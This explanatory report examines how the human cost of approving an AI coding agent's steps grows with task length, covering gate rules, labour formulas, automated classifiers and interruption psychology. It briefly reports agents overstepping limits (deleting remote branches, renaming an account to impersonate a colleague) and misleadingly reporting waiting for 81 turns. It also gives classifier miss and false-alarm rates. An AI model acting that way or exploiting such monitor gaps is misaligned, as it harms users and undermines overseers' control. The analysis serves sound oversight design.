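# How the cost of human approval grows with the length of an AI agent's task

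## What approval gating is and what makes up its cost

Approval gating is a way of supervising an AI agent in which the agent stops at certain points in a task and waits for a person to approve, correct or reject what it did or proposes to do. Organisations use gates because agents make mistakes that are hard to undo. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists an incident in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. Each stop takes somebody's time, and a longer task usually contains more stops. The question is whether the cost of approval grows faster than the length of the task, slower, or in proportion to it.

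### Agents, steps and gates

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data by the company that develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. The agent is built around a large language model, which takes in and produces text. Ordinary software called the harness runs the model in a loop. InfoQ (2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model's output may call for a tool, such as a file search or a test run. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message for the user.

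In each pass through this loop, called an *agent step*, the harness calls the model once and the model acts, usually through one tool call. A whole task takes n steps, and n can be large. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before the user gets a reply.

An *approval gate* is a point at which the loop stops until a person responds. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, use the slightly wider notion of a review point, where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other human input. The *gate spacing*, k, is the number of steps between one gate and the next, so a task of n steps has n/k gates, rounded up.

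### One task, from request to merge

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix invoices that show the wrong date to customers in some time zones. The agent needs 40 steps to search the code, read the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and run the test suite. Her team wants a gate every ten steps, so n = 40, k = 10 and there are four gates. The last gate is the decision to merge the change into the shared codebase.

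At the first gate, the agent has found that the shop stores dates without a time zone, and it proposes to change the stored format. The harness halts the loop and displays a request. The developer is busy with something else and notices it twelve minutes later. She has to remember what she asked for, read what the agent found, and work out whether the proposal is sound. She rejects it because another team's reports depend on the stored format, and she types a correction telling the agent to convert the date only when the invoice is displayed. The harness adds her correction to the prompt and calls the model again. She approves the requests at the second and third gates without corrections. At the fourth, she reads the finished change and merges it.

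Ten steps is a realistic spacing between approval gates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Coding tools have often required approval more frequently. When Anthropic introduced its automated alternative, its coding agent Claude Code required approval by default for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that this default prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. The number of gates in a task therefore depends heavily on the rule that triggers them.

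Gates also differ in what the person judges. The merge decision concerns finished code. A *runtime permission request* (the term used by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) concerns the agent's next operation, such as running a command, whose effects may never show up in the code. People do not review both with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues, in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), surveyed 203 developers and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These are self-reports from a non-representative sample, but they are reason enough not to assume that the two kinds of gate have the same cost.

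### Four costs

The first cost is the reviewer's *labour*, measured in person-minutes. At every gate, the reviewer needs time to get back into the task (the *resumption lag*), read what the agent did (*catch-up reading*), and then decide and perhaps write a correction. There can be a lot to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver must keep track of the agent's plan, goals, current state and earlier actions at each decision point.

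Removing gates does not eliminate all of this labour. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that checking moves to before and after the task: people set the limits of the agent's authority beforehand, then validate the result and repair the damage afterwards. The labour that gating adds is the difference between the total with gates and the total without them, which is smaller than the total time people spend at gates.

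Waiting for approval also delays the task, even when it takes none of the approver's time. The developer did other work during the twelve minutes before she noticed the first request, but the invoice fix made no progress. In Anthropic's usage data, the median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasts around 45 seconds. A twelve-minute wait is about sixteen times as long.

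Then there is the agent's computation. Model calls are stateless, which means that the model retains nothing between calls and the harness must send the full context every time. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) prices a single call as

$$C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O$$

where R is the amount of text the provider has already processed and stored (cached), W is new text that the provider will store, U is new text that it won't, O is the model's output, and each p is the price per unit of that kind of text. Caching matters a great deal here, because it can cut the price of repeated input to roughly a tenth, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026).

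Even so, the total amount of text sent grows quickly. If every step adds the same amount of text, the harness sends one unit at the first step, two at the second and so on, for a total of n(n+1)/2 units over n steps. That is 820 units for 40 steps and 3,240 for 80. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) formally derives the same pattern. Total input grows with the square of n if the harness replays the whole history, but in proportion to n if it sends only what each step depends on.

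An agent that never stops for approval incurs that growth too. Gating adds only the cost of requests and corrections, whose text stays in the prompt for every later call, and the cost of reloading the context if the provider's stored copy expires during a long pause.

The last cost is the harm from errors that nobody catches. Errors that the reviewer catches late cause *rework*, steps that the agent must redo. If the developer had overlooked the date format at the first gate and spotted it only at the merge, the 30 steps in between might have been wasted. But rework consists of more steps, more review and more waiting, which the other three costs already include, so a separate entry would count it twice.

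That harm can be substantial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions where one permission prompt contained a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. Anthropic ran this comparison in support of a product that replaces manual approval, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Still, a gate that catches anywhere near so few dangerous commands requires most of the labour and causes all of the delay of a good gate, while providing little of the protection.

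The main reason to distinguish these costs is that they can change independently. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned interface reduced labour by helping participants find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy, so they missed about as many errors as before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The second uses far more labour and has the worse outcome because the reviewer tires.

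A figure for human labour means little without the reliability achieved with it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises READY, a measurement method that fixes the reliability target first. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% target.

### The accounting

For labour, the sum runs over the gates:

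$$\text{Labour} = \sum_{i=1}^{n/k} (r_i + m_i + d_i)$$

Here r is the resumption lag at gate i, m is the catch-up reading and d is the time to decide. Elapsed time, meaning clock time from the start of the task to its end, is

$$\text{Elapsed} = n s + \sum_{i=1}^{n/k} (q_i + r_i + m_i + d_i)$$

where s is the average running time of one step and q is the *queueing delay*, the time a request waits before a reviewer starts on it. In both formulas n counts the steps the agent actually runs, redone ones included. This is how rework enters.

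In the invoice task, suppose that each step takes the agent half a minute. At each of the four gates, the agent waits an average of twelve minutes for the reviewer, who then takes one minute to resume the task, three to read and one to decide. The reviewer's labour is 4 × 5 = 20 minutes. The agent also works for 20 minutes, so the total elapsed time is 20 + 4 × 17 = 88 minutes.

Halving the spacing gives eight gates. If the reviewer reads only new work, each gate has half as much to read, so total reading stays at 12 minutes. Resuming and deciding double from 8 minutes to 16, and waiting doubles from 48 to 96. Labour rises to 28 minutes and elapsed time to 144. The time spent resuming, deciding and waiting therefore grows in proportion to the number of gates, while reading time stays the same. On a long task, however, the reviewer may well have to go back over earlier history, and total reading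 would then not stay constant.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) give the closest published accounting of this cost. They watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. In all 40 trials, the person first looked at the result (confirmation). In 35, they then searched the record for the fault (diagnosis), and in 33 they told the agent how to fix it (correction), after which the agent would normally redo the work from the faulty step. Their model adds up the expected time for these stages between one check and the next.

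It covers rework better than the two sums above because it assigns a probability to each place where the first error might fall, but it has no separate term for time spent waiting for a reviewer. It also treats everything before a verified step as correct, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out errors that reviewers miss. Participants failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials, although two of the five were debatable choices of hotel.

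### Linear, superlinear, sublinear

Cost is *linear* in task length if doubling the task doubles the cost, *superlinear* if doubling the task more than doubles it, and *sublinear* if the cost less than doubles. Starting from the 20 minutes of labour in the invoice example:

| Growth of labour | 40 steps | 80 steps | Labour per step at 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sublinear (with the square root of length) | 20 min | 28 min | 0.35 min |
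| Linear | 20 min | 40 min | 0.5 min |
| Superlinear (with the square of length) | 20 min | 80 min | 1 min |

The square root and the square are only examples; many other curves would qualify.

If gates come at a fixed interval, regardless of task length, and each costs the same, the total cost grows linearly with the length of the task because it is the number of gates times a constant. But a team may space its gates differently on long tasks, and the thirtieth gate may cost more or less than the third.

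Linear and quadratic growth hardly differ on a 40-step task, but they differ widely on a 400-step task, which takes the agent in the example 200 minutes. If the reviewer's labour grows linearly, it is also 200 minutes. That is the same one-to-one ratio as on the short task, so the gated agent is no further behind an ungated one, relative to the task's length. If labour grows with the square of the number of steps, it is 2,000 minutes, or ten for every minute the agent runs. In that case the gated agent's disadvantage grows as tasks get longer, and the pressure to drop the gates is greatest on the longest tasks.

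There are already signs of such pressure. Anthropic found that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks sent through its public API, but only 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests that approving each step may become less practical as steps multiply, or that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's site, says that oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. This is plausible, but Anthropic sells automated approval and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

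Direct measurements of how fast the cost grows are harder to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all its empirical evidence on oversight predates agents that work on long tasks, and that researchers have seldom tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions.

The different costs of approval may also grow at different rates. Labour could grow linearly with task length while delay grows faster, if the reviewer has a queue, and there is no neutral way to add a minute of attention, an hour of delay and an undetected fault together. The growth rate also depends on whether task length is measured in agent steps, elapsed time, or the hours a skilled person would need for the same job. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about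 half the time, but Anthropic points out that this figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs.

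## How many approvals a task needs under different rules

The rule for when the agent must stop determines the number of gates in the formulas for labour and elapsed time. The developer's team in the invoice example chose a gate every ten steps, but it could have required approval for every action, or only for a plan and a finished result. Depending on the rule, a 100-step task can have from about one to 100 gates, and a 1,000-step task from two to 1,000.

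| Rule | Gates in n steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | n | 100 | 1,000 |
| Every 20 steps | n/20 | 5 | 50 |
| Irreversible actions only, at 0.8% of actions | 0.008n | about 1 | 8 |
| Plan approval and final review | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, plus a final review | ⌊log₂(n/20)⌋ + 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Whenever the agent asks | depends on the agent | varies | varies |

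### Every action

If every action needs approval, a task with n actions needs n approvals. In practice, coding tools ask for fewer because they let harmless actions through. Under Claude Code's original default, for example, reading and searching needed no approval. Suppose a task has 100 actions, of which 40 read or search, 25 edit files and 35 run commands. The user would be asked for 60 approvals, or 600 for a task ten times as long with the same mix.

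Many users reduce the number of approvals themselves. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow an interpreter, such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do almost anything. If 25 of the 35 commands in the example run through Python, allowing Python reduces the prompts from 60 to 35. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, which reduces the prompts to zero.

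Use of full automatic approval also rises with experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, which followed whole Claude Code sessions, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in roughly 20% of them, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The sample only includes people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may differ from others in ways unrelated to growing trust. Some of the increase may also come from people changing a default that required manual approval.

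The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The agent doesn't stop and wait for an interruption as it does at an approval gate, but somebody still has to watch it. A labour formula that counts only time spent at gates leaves out the time spent watching.

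The closest thing to a direct count of approvals is the number of human interventions in Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions, which fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Without the number of steps per session, we can't calculate a rate per step.

The public API figures from the previous section don't show how many approvals a task needs either. Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on highly complex tasks, but this doesn't mean that such a task has 670 approvals in 1,000 steps. Anthropic could see only individual tool calls in this data, not whole sessions, and it had Claude judge from the context whether a person was involved in any way. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates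 as upper bounds.

### Every k steps

With an approval gate every 20 steps, a 100-step task needs 5 approvals and a 1,000-step task needs 50. The number of approvals grows linearly with task length, as it does when every action needs approval, but a gate every k steps requires only 1/k as many.

The best evidence on how organisations space approvals is the survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which is the source of the 68% figure in the previous section. They received 306 valid responses and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 60 of the 86 answered the one about steps before human intervention. Of those 60, 68% reported at most ten steps and 47% reported fewer than five.

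A limit of five steps would mean 200 stops in a 1,000-step task, but few of these systems probably attempt anything that long. In interviews accompanying the survey, 16 of 20 teams said their agents follow predefined workflows. An agent that finishes a small job in four steps and hands the answer to a user might well count as running fewer than five steps before a person intervenes. The survey is therefore better evidence that deployed agents run in short stretches than that people approve long tasks in small pieces.

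Another weakness of the sample is that Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events and professional networks between July and October 2025. They warn against reading the results as fixed prevalence estimates. When they include prototypes and research systems, more agents run for tens of steps or have no explicit limit. The interviews suggest that teams usually set their hard limits on steps or model calls by rules of thumb, so the popularity of ten steps isn't evidence that ten is a good spacing.

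### Only risky or irreversible actions

If only irreversible actions need approval, the number of approvals depends on what the agent does as well as how long it runs. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, Anthropic classed 0.8% of actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 100-step task would need 0.8 approvals on average, and a 1,000-step task would need 8.

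The number of approvals varies a lot around these averages. If irreversible actions occurred at random, about 45% of 100-step tasks would have none and so need no approval. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of task, since writing to customers involves many and reorganising code may involve none.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a failed run that shows the appeal of requiring approval only for actions that change something outside the agent. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague for the location of a code repository. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed the account it was logged in with to the colleague's name, and the other sent its question to the wrong person. Requiring approval only for external changes would have produced two requests, both at points where a person could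 have prevented the damage. Requiring approval for every action would have produced 98 requests, with those two mixed in among the rest.

But "risky" can cover many more actions than "irreversible". Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. If the other 10% all go to a person, a 100-step task needs 10 approvals and a 1,000-step task needs 100, about twelve times as many as at the 0.8% rate.

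False alarms increase the count further. Let p be the share of actions that are truly risky, m the share of those that the detector misses, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. If every flagged action goes to a person, then

$$\text{Gates} = n\,[\,p(1-m) + (1-p)f\,]$$

Because p is so small, the number of gates depends mainly on f, the false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's tests of the automatic check in Claude Code, a fast first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With p at 0.8%, the fast filter alone would produce about 92 gates in 1,000 steps, 84 of them false alarms, while the two stages together would produce about 11.

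In this calculation, reducing the number of gates from 92 to 11 nearly triples the number of dangerous actions missed. The calculation is only illustrative, because the miss rates come from 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, not from irreversible actions in general.

### A plan at the start and a review at the end

If a person must approve the plan and then the finished work, a task needs two approvals regardless of its length. Rejections add to the count because each revised plan also needs review. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. If every revision had the same chance of rejection, a task would need 1/(1 − 0.39), or about 1.6, plan reviews on average. With one review of the finished work, the total would be about 2.6, which still doesn't depend on the task's length.

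Developers also do work between the start and end of a task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four forms of oversight: setting controls before the agent starts, planning with it, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who deliberately focused on heavy users. The study can't show how common each form is, but it suggests that a task with two gates may need human effort at other points too.

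Under this rule, the amount of work behind each approval grows with the length of the task. The final review covers everything done since the plan, which is ten times as much on a 1,000-step task as on a 100-step one. Plan approval can only catch problems that are visible in the plan.

The analysis of 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives some idea of how much that might be. In 13 runs, the fault arose while the task was still being defined, and in another 24, it arose when an agent was making or revising a plan or choosing an action. Even if a reviewer could have spotted all 37 in the opening plan, which is a very generous assumption, that would leave 58 faults that arose in later phases, such as carrying out a step or interpreting its result. These numbers are rough because an AI model annotated the runs, reading each one once.

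### Final review for only some tasks

An organisation that handles many similar cases can go below one gate per task by reviewing only the results most likely to be wrong. This is the setting of READY, the measurement method mentioned in the previous section. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested it on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed kidney injury after a scan. The agent reports its confidence along with its answer. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the organisation accepts the answer, and otherwise a clinician reviews it. Overall reliability is

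$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct.

Chatrath and colleagues chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Of the two systems compared in the previous section, Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence better predicted which answers were wrong. With 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases reviewed and about 84% of the others right, R = 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

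No clinicians reviewed cases in this experiment, which instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. That assumption limits the reliability that any amount of review can achieve. At a reliability target of 85%, all 16 systems needed review of more than 90% of cases. The result for Sonnet 5 at the 76% target is fairly robust to the assumption and would still hold if reviewers got only 68% of their cases right.

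The exact percentages depend on the method. Some models report only a few distinct confidence levels, so the available thresholds are far apart and the organisation may have to review many more cases than the target requires. Two systems with identical accuracy needed review on 33.9% and 61.9% of cases, and the one that needed more review had the more informative confidence scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five distinct confidence levels and met the target only when every case was reviewed.

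READY is a good way to count reviews of finished work, but its results don't transfer to approvals in the middle of a task. Reviewing a finished audit doesn't affect how the agent produced it, so the researchers could try many thresholds on the same saved runs. A correction halfway through changes every later step, so measuring its effect would require rerunning the agent under each rule.

### Stops the agent asks for

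An agent can also decide when to consult a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that its questions increase faster with complexity than human interruptions do.

Only some of these stops are requests for approval. When Claude identified the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, approval or confirmation accounted for 11%. Other common reasons were offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for missing credentials or access (12%). But if the agent can't continue without an answer, the delay is the same whatever the reason.

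This is the only rule in the table that could plausibly make the number of gates grow faster than the task. Say an agent stops once every 50 steps on a simple task, or twice in 100 steps. If a 1,000-step task is also complex enough to double the rate, the agent stops 40 times, which is twenty times as many gates for a task ten times as long. However, Anthropic compared tasks by complexity, not by number of steps, and a long task may just be a simple one repeated many times.

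A low count can also be a bad sign, because the agent may fail to notice that it needs help. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The agent that renamed its own account reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply and never checked whether it had asked the right person.

### Gates that move further apart

A team could also begin with close supervision and relax it as the agent does well. Suppose the first gate comes at step 20 and each later gate comes at double the step number of the one before, with a final review at the end. A 100-step task then has gates at steps 20, 40, 80 and 100. A 1,000-step task has them at steps 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,000. Doubling the length of the task adds only one gate, so the number of gates grows with the logarithm of the length.

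The drawback is a long unsupervised stretch towards the end. It lasts 360 steps in the 1,000-step task, and it can be almost half of a task.

Concentrating gates near the start makes some sense if faults tend to enter early. In the failed runs analysed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. In a 100-step task that would be step 18, just before the first gate. In a 1,000-step task it would be step 180, and the next gate would come 140 steps later, at step 320. With only a plan approval and a final review, the same fault could go unnoticed for 820 steps. But most of the runs came from a collection with typical lengths of around 10 or 30 steps, so it's a guess that the pattern holds for 1,000.

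Trust is a weaker reason than it seems for widening the gaps between approvals as a task goes on. Anthropic's data show that people grant more freedom over hundreds of sessions as they come to trust a product, but not that an agent that has done well for 160 steps is less likely to go wrong in the next 160. A team that relies on its long record with a product might do better to start each new task with wider spacing than to put the first approval at step 20 again.

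### An automatic check in place of most prompts

Claude Code's default is now *auto mode*, in which a model takes over most approvals from the user. Reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

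A blocked action doesn't usually stop the task. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or sometimes asks the user for permission. The harness calls in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked by mistake, it would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty false blocks, so most 1,000-step tasks should finish without reaching the twenty-block limit.

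The number of times the agent stops for a human therefore falls sharply, but not to zero, because the agent still asks questions of its own. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If that ratio applied to the 100-step example with 60 prompts, about seven stops would remain. The comparison covers all Claude Code usage rather than the same tasks in both modes, so the effect on a given task could be quite different.

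Anthropic also reports that, among adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is a vendor's observational comparison, and the developers who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive or have had work that splits into more pull requests. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their quality.

Auto mode lets some dangerous actions through. Willison, writing on his weblog about the experiment with 1,053 testers, agrees that automatic checking is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past it. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action by hand.

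From 14 August 2026, auto mode was the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen otherwise. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through the API or cloud providers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. In August, it had planned to extend the default to Enterprise within about a month, but in October it was still promising to notify administrators before the change. Most individual users of Claude Code therefore no longer start under the rule with by far the most gates, approval for every action.

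Some users combine auto mode with manual approval. One engineer at Gusto, a software company, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The number of manual approvals in their tasks depends much more on how many steps affect live systems or other people than on how many steps the agent takes in total.

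## The time a reviewer needs to pick up an interrupted task

Each approval starts with a person returning to a task they had put aside. The invoice example assumed that the developer needed one minute at each gate to get back into the task, or four of her 20 minutes of labour in total. Psychologists have timed how quickly people resume interrupted tasks, mostly after interruptions of less than a minute. Their results help show what this time depends on and whether it should increase with the length of the task.

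### Time away is not resumption lag

*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides an interruption into parts. It begins with an alert, such as a ringing phone. The *interruption lag* is the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task. The *resumption lag* is the time between leaving that task and starting the original one again. Experimenters usually measure the resumption lag from when the original task reappears on the screen to the first click or key press.

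Suppose the developer hands over the invoice fix at 10:00. The agent stops for approval at 10:05, and she turns to the request at 10:17 and starts reading the agent's findings at 10:18. By 10:17 she has been away from the task for 17 minutes and the request has been pending for 12, but the resumption lag is the one minute between 10:17 and 10:18. Only that minute counts as labour on the invoice task, because she was doing other work before it.

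The four gates take 20 minutes of labour, five at each. Adding the twelve-minute wait at each gate would wrongly raise the total to 68 minutes. Popular accounts of interruptions often make this mistake, treating the whole time before someone returns to a task as time spent regaining concentration.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, cite a study by Gonzalez and Mark in which office workers switched tasks every three minutes on average, and one by Avrahami and Hudson in which people answered half of all instant messages within 15 seconds and 92% within five minutes. These figures measure how often people switch and how soon they respond, not how long they take to resume a task, but they do help us imagine what happens during the wait. At one switch every three minutes, the developer would change tasks about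 four times in twelve minutes, so she would return to the invoices with several other things on her mind.

The lag is harder to time for a reviewer than for a participant in a laboratory study. A participant clicking through a known sequence of buttons has one correct next click, which marks the end of the lag. A reviewer who opens a file might still be trying to remember what she wanted, or she might already be reading the agent's changes. Measuring the lag up to her first edit or decision would include that reading time.

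### Memory for goals

The experiments mostly test a theory that Altmann and Trafton (2002) set out in *Memory for goals*. A goal in their sense is a mental representation of an intention, such as "make sure the fix leaves the stored dates alone". Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. In its simplest form, the activation is

$$A = \ln\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

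where u is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal from memory and T is the time in seconds since they formed it. If they stop thinking about the goal, u stays the same while T grows, and activation falls.

Each doubling of T lowers activation by the same amount, about 0.35, so forgetting is fast at first and then slow. A goal loses as much activation between 15 and 30 seconds as it does between six and twelve minutes. In the model, a person who concentrates on a goal can retrieve it about ten times a second. After a second and a half of concentration, u is 15 and activation is about 2.5. A minute later, without further thought, activation is about 0.7. It reaches zero after 225 seconds, and below zero the person can no longer retrieve the goal unaided.

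Trafton and colleagues regard this simple equation as reasonable only up to a few tens of seconds, so that last number isn't a forecast for office work. But it does show why cues matter so much in the theory. Goals formed during an interruption are more recent than the suspended one and so tend to be more active. To bring the old goal back, the person needs to come across something they associate with it.

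The cue has to be present both when people leave the task and when they return, because they associate it with their goal by having both in mind before they leave. If the developer was looking at the name of the invoice module when she handed over the work, seeing that name in the agent's request can remind her of what she wanted. A notification that only announces a pending approval gives her a much weaker cue.

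Altmann and Trafton tested the model on existing data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between pegs and have to remember moves they planned earlier. Under the model, players would need one to two seconds to fix each new goal in memory. On moves that required planning, they took about 2.4 seconds per goal in both the four-disk and the five-disk version. Those 2.4 seconds also include the time to work out the goal, so the data are compatible with the prediction but test it only loosely.

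A rival explanation of the same forgetting is that other goals interfere with the suspended one and the passage of time matters less. Monk and colleagues accept that interference contributes strongly, and argue only that decay also plays a part. If interference dominates, a reviewer who handles four unrelated tasks during a twelve-minute wait should forget more than one who sits through a single uneventful meeting of the same length.

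### How the lag changes with the interruption

In Monk and colleagues' first experiment, twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the software replaced the recorder with a different task, in which they followed a moving aeroplane with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. After an interruption, they took 1.55 seconds on average to make their next correct click on the recorder, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when nobody interrupted them. They took longer to resume after longer interruptions.

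A second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The average lags closely followed the curve

$$\text{lag} = 1{,}032 + 189.4\,\ln t$$

with the lag in milliseconds and the interruption length t in seconds. This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. Most of the rise came early, and the lags after 38 and 58 seconds did not differ reliably. Monk and colleagues concluded that the curve began to flatten somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds.

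This helps explain why earlier researchers often found that an interruption's length had no effect. Gillie and Broadbent, for example, used interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, which are both on the flat part of the curve. They also compared overall performance before and after the interruption, which can hide a half-second delay in the first action. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) did find an effect when they timed the next move in the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi, after interruptions of 6 and 18 seconds.

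People also take longer to resume a task after a more demanding interruption. In a third experiment, Monk and colleagues assigned each of 36 students to one of three kinds of interruption. The average lag was 1.32 seconds after a blank screen, 1.61 after the aeroplane task and 1.79 after a task in which students had to compare each spoken letter with the previous one. As interruptions got longer, the lag rose more than three times as steeply with the letter task as with the blank screen. Hodgetts and Jones also found that people resumed more slowly after more complex interruptions. The usual explanation is that an undemanding interruption leaves people free to keep rehearsing what they were about to do.

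These numbers can't be applied directly to an approval gate. Extending the curve gives a lag of 2.3 seconds after the developer's 17 minutes away and 3.1 seconds after 16 hours, which is too short for getting back into a half-finished software change the next morning. Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about interruptions longer than one minute, and their participants could see the recorder's state and only had to remember which button came next. The more useful result is that the lag rises quickly at first, then slowly, as interruptions get longer.

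### Returning to the wrong place

People can resume a task quickly but at the wrong step. When people repeatedly worked through a fixed sequence of steps, the rate at which they resumed at the wrong step more than doubled after interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds and more than tripled after interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds. They were usually off by one step, and they were no worse at carrying out the steps themselves. After the shorter interruptions, there was no measurable delay before they continued, so timing them would not have revealed the errors.

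In Monk and colleagues' second experiment, wrong first clicks rose from 2% after 3-second interruptions to 10% after 38- or 58-second interruptions. The lags in the previous section exclude these clicks. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by believing she had already checked the effect on other teams' reports when she had only meant to.

Monk, in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, found that interruptions continued to affect performance after the person's first action on resuming the task. Any resulting slowdown would add to the reading or decision time in the labour formula, so an estimate based on the resumption lag alone would be too low.

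It is less clear whether interruptions make the decision itself worse. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no overall decline in the quality of people's choices and no evidence that an interruption changed how they gathered information. The results suggest that people remembered part of what they had seen before the break and combined it with what they saw afterwards. However, Monk and colleagues cite a study by Speier, Valacich and Vessey in which interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks and harmed them on complex ones. Approving a run of the test suite is probably a simple decision, while approving a change to the stored date format, which affects another team, is much closer to a complex one.

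### What is different about an agent's task

In the laboratory, the interrupted task does not change while the person is away. When the students in Monk and colleagues' experiment returned to the video recorder, it was in the state in which they had left it, and the software put the cursor back in its old position. An agent keeps working while its reviewer is away, so when she returns she has to recover her own goal and learn what has changed. In the labour formula, the resumption lag r represents the time to recover the goal, and m represents the catch-up reading.

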